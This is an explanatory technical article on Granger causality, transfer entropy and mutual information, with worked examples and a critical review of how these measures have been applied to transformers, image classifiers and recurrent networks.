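# Granger causality, transfer entropy and mutual information inside neural networks

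## What do Granger causality, transfer entropy and mutual information measure?

Mutual information, Granger causality and transfer entropy are statistics that describe how the parts of a system depend on one another. All three are observational, meaning that researchers compute them from recorded activity without changing the system. Mutual information, which comes from the information theory Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is the same in both directions. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) defined Granger causality as how much better one series of measurements can be predicted when a second series' past is added to the first one's own past. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced transfer entropy, which expresses this improvement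 in units of information.

Economists and neuroscientists use the two directed measures, Granger causality and transfer entropy, to infer which parts of a system influence which others. For example, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* used a Granger analysis to test whether a mouse's expectation about the next stimulus, decoded from one brain region, helps predict the expectation decoded from another. Some researchers now apply these measures to artificial neural networks, where the recordings are activations, the numbers or vectors of numbers that parts of a network produce while processing an input. A component is any part that a researcher treats as a unit, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

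### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every value x that the variable can take. Schreiber interprets the result as the average number of bits that the most efficient code needs to record independent draws of the variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

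Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once an observer knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Swapping X and Y in the right-hand formula changes nothing, and this is why mutual information has no direction. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows a third variable:

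I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

A numerical example with two coin flips illustrates these points. Two independent fair bits, A and B, are the inputs to both an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if the inputs differ.

| A | B | Probability | A AND B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
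| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The AND output is 1 in one row out of four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. An observer who learns that A is 0 knows that the output is 0, but one who learns that A is 1 still has one bit of uncertainty, because the output then equals B. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between A and the output is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. If the observer already knows B, an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty remains, and learning A removes all of it. The conditional mutual information between A and the output given B is therefore 0.5 bits, which is more than the 0.31 bits A provides when B is unknown.

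XOR is an extreme case of this. Its output has an entropy of 1 bit. If only A is known, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mutual information between A and the output is zero. If B is already known, learning A determines the output, so the conditional mutual information between A and the output given B is 1 bit.

Synergy is information about a target that is available only from several sources taken together, as in an XOR gate. Redundancy is information about a target that each of several sources carries on its own, as when one source is a copy of another. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) point out in *Information Flows?* that conditioning on one source removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information. The conditional quantity can therefore be smaller or larger than the unconditional one, so conditioning does not amount to subtracting a variable's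 influence. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, examined all sixteen gates with two binary inputs. For AND, the inputs' individual contributions add up to 0.62 bits, 0.19 bits less than the output's entropy.

### Granger's test

The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested in 1956 that one series causes another if the past of the first improves predictions of the second. *Clive Granger*, a memoir by Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), recounts that the economist took up the idea after studying Wiener's paper. Granger gave it a form that researchers could apply to data.

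Granger's definition starts from an ideal forecaster who has all the information in the universe up to the previous moment. Y causes X if the forecaster's errors about X have a smaller variance with Y's past than without it. Granger called this forecaster "completely unreal" and replaced the universe with a specified set of recorded series, and the best predictor of any kind with the best linear predictor. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set", though most later users have dropped the qualifiers.

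With one source Y and one target X, the procedure has three steps.

1. Fit the target on its own past: Xₜ = a₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + aₘXₜ₋ₘ + eₜ. The variance of the error eₜ is the restricted variance.
2. Refit with the source's past added: Xₜ = a′₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + a′ₘXₜ₋ₘ + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + bₘYₜ₋ₘ + e′ₜ. The variance of the new error e′ₜ is the full variance.
3. Compare the two: F(Y→X) = ln(restricted variance / full variance).

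Granger's paper compared the variances directly. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) gives the logarithm of the ratio of the variances, F, as the standard measure. F cannot be negative, because setting every b to zero in the second regression gives the first.

Suppose Y is pure noise with variance 1, and each value of X is the previous value of Y plus fresh noise, also with variance 1. X's own past does not help predict X, so the restricted variance is 1 + 1 = 2. Adding Y's past leaves only the fresh noise, with variance 1, so F is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the other direction F is zero, because past values of X and Y do not help predict Y. If F were positive in both directions, Granger would have called the relationship feedback.

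In a finite sample, even an irrelevant source will reduce the error slightly by chance. Researchers therefore usually test whether the estimate is larger than chance would produce, using the chi-squared distribution that it follows in large samples when the true F is zero. Granger wanted a stricter test based on forecasting data outside the sample, and according to Hendry and Teräsvirta, he was disappointed that most people tested on the data they had used for fitting. Fitting the two regressions separately can also add bias and variance to the estimate. *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2017) describes methods that avoid this by deriving both variances from a single full regression.

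F depends on the variance of the noise as well as the strength of the connection, so it is a mistake to read it as connection strength. In the example above, if the connection from Y to X stays the same but the variance of the fresh noise rises from 1 to 3, the restricted variance becomes 4, the full variance becomes 3, and F drops from 0.69 to 0.29. *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* (Barrett and Barnett, 2013) defends this behaviour on the grounds that F is meant to measure the reduction in prediction error, not to recover the coefficients of the underlying mechanism. That is a fair defence, but anyone who wants to know how a circuit works will often want the coefficients.

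### Transfer entropy

Schreiber came to the problem from physics, where researchers had been using time-delayed mutual information to track how information moves through a system. The delay gives the measure a nominal direction, but the measure does not distinguish information that one part passes to another from information that both parts hold because of a shared history or input.

Mutual information can be high even when transfer entropy is zero. Suppose two lights blink in step, strictly alternating between on and off. The state of one light determines the state of the other, both now and at the next blink, so their mutual information is 1 bit with or without a delay. The transfer entropy is zero because each light's own past already predicts its next state perfectly, and the other light adds nothing. Schreiber found the same two values in a simulated chain of coupled elements, which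 fell into an alternating pattern at one setting of the coupling.

The remedy is to condition on the target's past. In the simplest version, with one step of history, the transfer entropy from Y to X is

T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ,Yₜ) = I(Xₜ₊₁;Yₜ|Xₜ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the target's next value given its present value, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the source's present value is also known. Transfer entropy is therefore a conditional mutual information rather than an entropy, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes. The general version uses several past values of each series, and the analyst has to choose how many.

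Suppose Y is a fair coin flipped at every step, and X copies Y's previous value with probability 3/4 and takes the opposite value otherwise. X's past doesn't help predict its next value, so the entropy of that value given X's past is 1 bit. Knowing Y's previous value as well reduces this entropy to 0.81 bits. The transfer entropy from Y to X is the difference, 0.19 bits, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero.

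Schreiber also tried transfer entropy on recordings of the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions. Transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a considerable range of resolutions, which was consistent with the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber added that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger, and the calculation can't rule this out.

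The resemblance to Granger's test is plain, and for one class of data it is exact. Variables are jointly Gaussian if every combination of them follows the bell curve together. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance: it equals ½ ln(2πe × variance), in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms instead of base 2. Transfer entropy is a difference between two such entropies. The constants cancel and leave

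T(Y→X) = ½ ln(restricted variance / full variance) = F(Y→X) / 2

Barnett and colleagues proved this in 2009 for both single variables and groups of variables. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) restates the result in bits, dividing by ln 2 to convert from nats. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, F was ln 2, so the transfer entropy is about 0.35 nats, or exactly half a bit.

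For Gaussian data, transfer entropy's sensitivity to nonlinear relationships, a common reason for preferring it, therefore gives no advantage over Granger causality. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) shows that the two linear regressions already capture the whole difference in entropy. On other data, the measures can differ. For example, if X is the square of Y's previous value plus noise, and Y is as often positive as negative, a linear regression finds no relationship, but the transfer entropy is above zero.

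Transfer entropy is more general than Granger causality but harder to estimate. Granger causality needs two variances, and its distribution under the null hypothesis is well understood. Transfer entropy needs whole probability distributions, which must be estimated from samples. Barnett and colleagues warned that the obvious method, sorting continuous values into bins and counting them, often fails to converge to the correct value. In 2009 they knew of no general result on the distribution of the estimates that would make significance testing easy.

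Both measures extend to systems with more than two parts. Conditional transfer entropy, which some papers call causation entropy, conditions on the past of other components as well as the target's own. Writing X⁻, Y⁻ and Z⁻ for the pasts of the three series:

T(Y→X|Z) = H(X|X⁻,Z⁻) − H(X|X⁻,Y⁻,Z⁻)

Granger causality also has a conditional form, in which Z's past enters both regressions, and for Gaussian data it is still twice the conditional transfer entropy. The conditional version is mainly used to tell direct from indirect influence, which requires having recorded Z. If Y drives Z and Z drives X, the plain transfer entropy from Y to X can be positive even though there is no direct link between them. In an example from James and colleagues, it falls to zero after conditioning on Z. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives the same contrast for branching networks,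 where transfer entropy without the right conditioning implies many links that do not exist.

### Prediction and intervention

Wiener and Granger used "cause" to mean something that comes before its effect and carries information about the effect that, in the wording of *New Levels of Language Processing Complexity and Organization Revealed by Granger Causation*, "is not present anywhere else in a system". Knowing the cause would therefore improve a forecast of the effect, but the definition does not cover what would happen if someone intervened to change the supposed cause.

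Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the do-operator to answer that second question. The expression P(Y|X=x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y|do(X=x)) is the probability of Y if someone forces X to equal x. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that sets its value from its causes. The operation do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged, as *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* describes. In a diagram of the system, this deletes every arrow that points into X.

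A barometer needle can predict a storm without influencing it. Suppose that air pressure each hour is high or low with equal chance, that the needle always follows it, and that a storm breaks an hour after low pressure and at no other time. In the recorded data, a low needle is always followed by a storm an hour later. Past storms do not help to predict the next one, so the transfer entropy from the needle to the storm is one bit. If someone pushes the needle to low by hand, the pressure does not change, and the chance of a storm stays at one half. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables related although neither influences the other.

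Granger wrote in 1969 that leaving a relevant series out of the analysis could produce "spurious causality". Barnett and colleagues, who defend the method, hold that only perturbing a system and watching the consequences can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously. Observational data can still support causal conclusions if the analyst adds assumptions about what causes what, which the barometer's record alone does not contain. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasizes stating those assumptions.

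From here on, "intervention" means setting or changing a component's value and observing what follows. Researchers can do this routinely in a neural network, but seldom with any precision in a brain or an economy.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the work on neural networks concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer turns each token into a vector and adds information about the token's position. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

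In the first of a layer's two stages, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head multiplies the running vectors by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by another learned matrix to produce its output. A causal mask gives later positions zero weight, so the fifth token can draw only on the first five. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024), which trains transformers to estimate transfer entropy from data, gives the formal definition of attention.

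The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. In the second stage, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, and the layer adds that result to the stream as well. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a head in a late layer can use the output of a head in an early layer, even if the layers between them did not use it.

A forward pass is one complete run of the network, from the input tokens through every layer to the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token. A researcher can record every activation during the pass. They can also overwrite an activation and let the remaining layers run on the altered value, which implements the do-operator in software.

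## What stands in for time and chance inside a trained network?

Granger and Schreiber defined their measures for random processes over time, but a forward pass is neither random nor a time series. After training, the same prompt produces the same activations on every run, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and a constant has zero entropy. *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (Barham, 2025) maps information flow between a transformer's components. Using transfer entropy this way requires choosing what varies and what counts as earlier and later.

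Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because estimating a probability takes many observations of the same variable. *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* (Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to get them. If a process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, every moment of one long recording supplies another sample. Otherwise, researchers can repeat the experiment and pool the samples taken at the same moment after the stimulus in each repetition. This gives a separate estimate for each moment but requires far more computing. Wollstadt and colleagues put the computing time at 8,200 hours for one experimental condition with 15 people, before they moved the work to graphics processors.

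A researcher can easily run a thousand prompts through a network, record the same component at the same layer and position each time, and treat the thousand values as draws of one random variable. All the randomness comes from the choice of prompts, so any score computed from these values depends on both the network and the prompts. For example, if every prompt is in English, a head whose output depends only on the language of the text always gives the same output, so every measure will be zero for it, even if the rest of the network uses that output.

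There are four orderings that can serve as time.

| Time axis | One sample | Source of randomness | Do the statistics stay constant along the axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recurrent network's own clock | One update step, or one run | Inputs, starting states, any noise in the updates | Sometimes, once the activity settles |
| Training step | One value per update, or one training run | Starting weights, order of the training data | No, because learning changes them |
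| Layer depth | One input, at a fixed token position | Choice of inputs | No, because every layer has its own weights |
| Token position or generation step | One text, or one position in a text | Choice of texts, sampled tokens | No, because later positions have more context |

### Recurrent steps and training steps

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same rule to its own state, so it comes closest to the processes Schreiber had in mind. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) computes transfer entropy between neighbouring cells of a neural cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell uses the same small network to update its state from the states around it. Each cell has a real past, which feeds into its next state. Because the update rule depends only on the previous step, the paper conditions on one step of history. One step is enough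 only if the recorded value captures the cell's whole state. Otherwise, older values can carry information about the unrecorded part.

Training steps also form a real sequence, because each update starts from the weights the last one left. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) followed a classifier as it learned to distinguish pictures of dresses, sneakers and bags. The classifier was a tensor network, a format physicists developed for quantum systems to represent very large arrays in compressed form. The team computed transfer entropy between quantities belonging to the three classes, using each quantity's values over successive sweeps of training.

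This is an awkward fit for the measure. The run included grokking, a sudden improvement on new data some time after a model has fitted its training data, so probabilities estimated from the whole run would mix two regimes. The update rule in the paper also sums over all the training images, so nothing random happens after the starting point. Most neural networks train on random batches of data, which adds some chance, but a researcher who wants real repetitions still has to train the network many times.

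### Layer depth and the missing past

A forward pass runs through the layers in a fixed order, so layer number is an obvious substitute for time. The residual stream has a usable past along this axis because each layer adds to what the previous one left. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the stream in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B at 64 successive points, two per layer. They recorded a vector of 4,096 numbers at each point, for only the last token of each of 1,000 text samples. The correlation between a number's value at one point and its value at the next was above 0.8 even in early layers, and it rose with depth. The activations also grew larger, while the mutual information between successive points fell sharply in the early layers. Because these statistics change so much with depth, an analyst can't pool across layers and has to estimate each step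 separately from many inputs.

Granger causality and transfer entropy both subtract what the target's own past already explains, but an attention head has no such past. It belongs to one layer and produces one output per token position in each forward pass, so the analyst has to invent a past for it.

Mechanistic Validity, an online catalogue of methods for testing claims about transformers, gives several versions. The formula in its *C07 — Granger Causality* predicts head *j* in one layer from head *j* in the layer before, with and without the source head. But these are different heads with different weights, and the number they share is arbitrary. Swapping two heads within a layer, weights included, would leave the function the network computes unchanged, yet it could change this score.

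Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* conditions on the target's "own earlier state" from one layer before, which raises the same difficulty. The site's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* instead conditions on all the other components that could influence the target. The site lists the same script under all three definitions, although they can give different answers for the same pair of heads.

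For example, suppose each prompt contains two independent fair bits, *s* in the current token and *a* in an earlier token. Head A, in layer 2, copies *a* to the current position. Head B, in layer 5, reads both bits from the residual stream and outputs their sum, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the entropy of B's output is 1.5 bits. The table gives the transfer entropy from A to B for four choices of B's past.

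| What the analyst uses as B's past | Uncertainty about B given this past (bits) | Uncertainty after adding A's output (bits) | Transfer entropy from A to B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer-4 head unrelated to either bit | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A layer-4 head that also outputs *a*, to a part of the stream that B does not read | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The stream at the current position as it enters layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
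| The stream at the current position as it enters layer 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all four cases B uses A's output in the same way, so forcing A's bit from 0 to 1 raises B's output by exactly 1. The rows differ only in what the analyst counts as the past, or in the behaviour of a head whose output B does not use.

The zero in the last row would appear for any head, because a head computes its output from the stream that enters its layer. Once an analyst conditions on all of that stream, at every position the head can read, no earlier component can add information about the output. In practice, a measured zero may be meaningless, because a linear regression with 4,096 predictors can fit 1,000 samples perfectly even if the predictors are noise.

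The stream as it enters A's layer seems the most sensible choice for the past, because the score then measures the information A brought to this position that was not already there. The score still depends on what else the analyst includes in the past. If the past also includes the stream at the earlier token, it already contains *a*, and the score drops from 1 bit to 0.

Some papers use the name "transfer entropy" for quantities that don't involve the past. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, looked for attention layers they could remove from an image classifier. Their "transfer entropy" is the entropy of the network's final output minus the output's entropy when they bypass a given attention layer. This is an intervention on the network, and it may well suit their purpose better than Schreiber's measure would. *How Many Tokens Do 3D Point Cloud Transformer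 Architectures Really Need?* (2025) uses the term for the change in information after merging tokens. Scores from these papers are not comparable with Schreiber's original transfer entropy.

### What the architecture already settles

A transformer's design fixes the direction of influence between its parts, which is often what researchers want to find out about a brain or an economy. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains that data moves between token positions only through attention. The causal mask lets it move only forward. Within a forward pass, a head can influence only heads in later layers, at the same position or a later one. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads that could be linked, each in only one direction.

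A positive score from a later head to an earlier one therefore can't indicate feedback within the pass. Mechanistic Validity interprets high transfer entropy in both directions as a sign of a shared input, but a backward score can be positive without one. In the example above, if the analyst uses an unrelated head as A's past, the score from B to A is 0.5 bits because B's output partly reveals A's bit. Since the true backward influence is zero, backward scores show how large the measure can be when there is no influence.

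How strongly the network uses each permitted link remains to be learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studies links between features, which are patterns found by a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. According to the paper, every feature has some effect on every feature in later layers at the same or later tokens, but the vast majority of these effects are weak. One important link runs from a feature that marks plural subject nouns, such as "dogs", to a later-layer feature that helps select a plural verb. Anthropic's attribution graphs, described on its Transformer Circuits Thread, likewise represent a forward pass with links that show the influence of one feature on another in a later layer.

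If nearly every permitted link has some effect, testing whether a link exists is not very informative. With enough data, even a negligible effect can become statistically significant. The size of the score matters more, but Granger's F is hard to interpret because it depends on both the strength of a link and the amount of noise.

### Token position and generation

Every component has a value at every token position, so a head has a series of earlier outputs. These earlier values carry information. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features persist longer across the tokens of natural documents than across shuffled ones, and that feature activations from earlier tokens help reconstruct the current token's state, while activations from shuffled documents do not.

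In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between activations a given number of tokens apart depends on where in the text they are. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows steadily with position, and the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Comparing many texts at one position is therefore safer than treating the positions of a single text as repeated samples.

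While a transformer processes a prompt, a head's output at one position cannot reach the same head at the next position, because information only moves up through the layers. The two outputs resemble each other because they depend on overlapping text. Conditioning on the earlier output can remove some of that shared context, but the head carries no memory of its own between positions that could be removed.

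The same caution applies to the linear model in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is fit to the activations of a single layer. The model describes each feature as a weighted sum of features at earlier tokens and other features at the same token, plus noise. The same-token terms are useful because transfer entropy uses only the strict past and leaves such relationships out. But features in the same layer do not feed into one another, so the weights summarize dependence and are not connections in the network. The noise stands for whatever the linear model fails to capture, and it isn't in the network either.

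Generation introduces real chance because the program draws each new token at random from the model's probabilities and feeds it back in as input. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) compares a transformer to the autoregressive models that economists use. In a transformer, however, the weights on earlier tokens change with the text, the dependence on the past is nonlinear, and there is no noise term. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens, and it disappears if the program always picks the most probable one.

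A late layer at one step can influence an early layer at the next only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice can carry at most 16.6 bits, much less than the thousands of numbers in the residual stream can carry.

### Does a prompt Granger-cause the next token?

Bai applies Granger's definition to generated text, with the whole prompt as the source. The prompt Granger-causes the token Uᵢ at step i if, for some set of tokens 𝒜,

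P(Uᵢ ∈ 𝒜 | prompt, tokens generated so far) ≠ P(Uᵢ ∈ 𝒜 | tokens generated so far)

with positive probability. Bai argues that an informative prompt meets this condition at every step. The treatise concludes that a language model's apparent reasoning "reduces to Granger causal inference", which belongs on the lowest of Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

The claim about prompts is true but close to circular. Bai calls a prompt informative if the model's output depends on it, which is nearly what the test checks. The test also needs prompts that vary, because conditioning on a constant prompt cannot change any probability.

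The definition also doesn't depend on how much the probability changes. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has written "Canber". The next token is almost certainly "ra", with or without the question. The question passes the test whether it raises the probability from 0.998 to 0.999 or from 0.01 to 0.99. A transformer with the prompt in its context can use it at every step, so the probabilities with and without the prompt would almost never be exactly equal.

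Some simpler models fail the test. If a model predicts each word only from the word before, the prompt directly affects the first generated word, but it doesn't help predict the second once the first is known. If a model uses the last two words, the prompt can also help predict the second generated word, but not the third once the first two are known. The test can therefore show how many earlier words a model's predictions depend on.

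Passing the Granger test does not show what the model does with the text. A table of memorized answers could pass, and so could a program that performs long division on numbers in the prompt and picks at random between two ways of writing the result. Passing is therefore no evidence of an upper limit on reasoning. Bai also argues for a limit from Pearl's result that observational data alone is not enough to answer questions about interventions, but that argument does not depend on the Granger test.

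A more informative version would take a single word of the prompt as the source and measure how many bits it adds about the next token, given all the other text. A language model outputs its exact probabilities for the next token, so the uncertainty given the full text needs no estimation. Calculating the uncertainty without that word requires a probability for every word that could have stood in its place, and the analyst has to decide where those probabilities come from.

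## What have transfer entropy and Granger-style tests been used for in neural networks?

Most work that applies transfer entropy inside neural networks has tried to make them more accurate or faster to train, and less of it has tried to explain how they work. The neural network uses listed in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* all aim to improve training or predictions. A gain in accuracy does not show that the transfer entropy values correctly describe which parts of the network influence which.

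### Feedback links in an image classifier

Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, added feedback to AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier whose connections all run forwards. The idea came from the brain's visual system, where connections from later areas back to earlier ones can amplify a signal. They tested the modified network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes.

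1. Train the ordinary network.
2. Run it on all the pictures, and record each node as 1 if its activation is above 0.001 and as 0 otherwise.
3. Within each class, calculate the transfer entropy from each node to nodes in later layers, treating successive pictures as successive moments. Average the results over the ten classes.
4. Wherever the average is below a threshold, add a feedback link from the later node to the earlier one. Links that span more layers get larger weights, but all of them are smaller than the smallest weight in the original network.

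Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.6%. It fell to 18.3% when the team shuffled the feedback weights at random, and reached at most 87.1% when all the links had the same small weight. The arrangement of the feedback therefore mattered a great deal, but these controls don't show that transfer entropy was responsible. Shuffling changes both which nodes are linked and how the weights depend on the number of layers spanned. A better control would keep the weight for each span and pick the pairs of nodes at random. The test was also not fully independent, because the team calculated transfer entropy from all 60,000 pictures and their labels, including the 10,000 used to measure accuracy.

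Using the order of the pictures as the time axis is a more serious problem. AlexNet keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so a node's activation on the eighth picture depends on that picture alone. If the pictures come in random order, activations on the seventh picture can't help predict those on the eighth. The transfer entropy between two nodes is then zero, even if one is an exact copy of the other. With 6,000 pictures in a class, the estimate would rise by chance to only about 0.0002 bits.

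Yet Herzog and colleagues give an average of 0.8 for the original network, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two-valued nodes. Their calculation probably departed from the published formula. The alternative is that the order of the pictures carried a lot of information, which is unlikely because they also found that a node's own past was of little use in predicting its next value. In either case, the 0.8 is a poor guide to which nodes influence which others.

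### Transfer entropy in the training rule

Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, used transfer entropy during training in networks with a single hidden layer. For each training example, they recorded whether each neuron's output was above a threshold, and they calculated transfer entropy between neurons in neighbouring layers with a lag of one example. They then multiplied the usual correction to each weight by one minus the transfer entropy. They aimed to leave a connection alone if it already passed information well.

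On the XOR problem, the modified network needed an average of 62 passes through the training data (epochs), and the ordinary network needed 250. The paper prints 349.9 for the ordinary network, which must be an error because no run lasted more than 300 epochs. Both networks used a learning rate of about 0.025, so they changed their weights in small steps. The ordinary network learned faster with a learning rate of about 0.1, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage.

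The team also trained both networks on ten small datasets. The modified network needed fewer epochs on all ten. It was more accurate on six and less accurate on four. The epoch counts exclude a first stage of training, in which the team calculated the transfer entropy values.

Transfer entropy between two binary series, calculated from their frequencies, must lie between 0 and 1 bit, but Moldovan and colleagues mention negative values and values as large as 6. A value of 6 makes the multiplier −5, which moves the weight in the wrong direction by five times the normal step. They acknowledge that the negative values don't fit their formula and attribute them to noise and small samples. Training still took fewer epochs, so a number can help a network learn without being a valid measure of influence. They also ran a control experiment that gave every connection the same fixed value, which would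 have tested whether the transfer entropy mattered, but they give no figures for it.

Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, extended the method to larger image classifiers. To save time, they calculated transfer entropy only between the last two layers, using a sliding window of recent examples. The table shows what each network needed to reach a target accuracy.

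| Dataset | Epochs with transfer entropy | Epochs without | Total time with transfer entropy (seconds) | Total time without (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6 | 10,550 | 492 |
| FashionMNIST | 23 | 28 | 1,720 | 1,162 |
| STL-10 | 5 | 7 | 128 | 53 |
| SVHN | 9 | 11 | 4,587 | 5,369 |
| USPS | 3 | 3 | 1,138 | 102 |

Training took fewer epochs on four of the five datasets, which fits the "accelerated" in the title, but total training time rose on four of the five and was 21 times as long on CIFAR-10. When the team applied the method to the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the picture, training failed to converge.

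Moldovan and colleagues found that accuracy still improved when they used a random 10% of the neurons. They compare this to dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Many kinds of disturbance and damping help networks learn, so the gains may not depend on the transfer entropy values themselves. Replacing those values with random numbers would test this.

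### Watching a network learn

Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie then used transfer entropy to observe training without altering it. In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024), they plotted transfer entropy between neighbouring layers as networks learned. They offered this as a replacement for plots of the mutual information between a network's layers and its input and output, which researchers had used to study whether networks compress their input. They tested small classifiers with one to three hidden layers and larger ones based on AlexNet. They again treated the sequence of training examples as time and reduced each neuron's output to 0 or 1 when estimating transfer entropy.

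Transfer entropy was highest between the last layers and fell as accuracy rose. It jumped at the start of each epoch and then declined. Moldovan and colleagues interpret the decline as compression, in which the network learns general features and discards irrelevant detail.

Part of this pattern could come from the estimator, because short series inflate the estimate. For two unrelated neurons that are each active half the time, the expected estimate is about 0.07 bits after 20 examples and 0.007 bits after 200. In the networks with one hidden layer, the series grew longer during each epoch, so the estimate would have fallen within an epoch even if the neurons were unrelated.

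Changes in the weights might instead explain why transfer entropy declines from one epoch to the next. Large weight corrections early in training shift many neurons' outputs at once, which can make one neuron's output useful for predicting another's on the next example. The corrections shrink as the errors do, so transfer entropy would fall along with the loss.

The paper compares its curves with accuracy and loss. It would also help to compare them with curves from shuffled series, because shuffling removes any real transfer but keeps the effect of a short sample. This comparison needs care because the statistics change during training, a problem that *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses in groups of learning agents.

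Transfer entropy can be estimated without reducing every output to 0 or 1. For their tensor network, Pomarico and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids bins. They then averaged it over all the pairs of units belonging to two classes.

### Evolved and trained recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, transfer entropy can condition on actual past states. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) examines whether the way a network learns affects how information moves through it. Each network had 16 recurrent nodes and had to identify which of eight blocks appeared during four time steps.

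Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks by backpropagation, the usual method, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error. They produced another 50 with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to copies of a network and favours the copies that perform best. All 100 performed perfectly. The researchers then split each node's values at the median and calculated the transfer entropy from groups of 1 to 15 nodes to a single target node, conditioning on one step of the target's past.

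Transfer entropy per source node was highest for groups of three in the evolved networks and for groups of two in the others. This difference is more informative than the peaks themselves, because a peak at some small group size is almost inevitable when a binary target can receive at most 1 bit from any number of sources.

The results for large groups are harder to interpret. The data consist of 24 input sequences of four steps each, or 96 steps in total, while a group of seven nodes has 128 possible states. The state of a large group can therefore identify the sequence and the step, which is enough to predict the target's next value whether or not the target uses those nodes.

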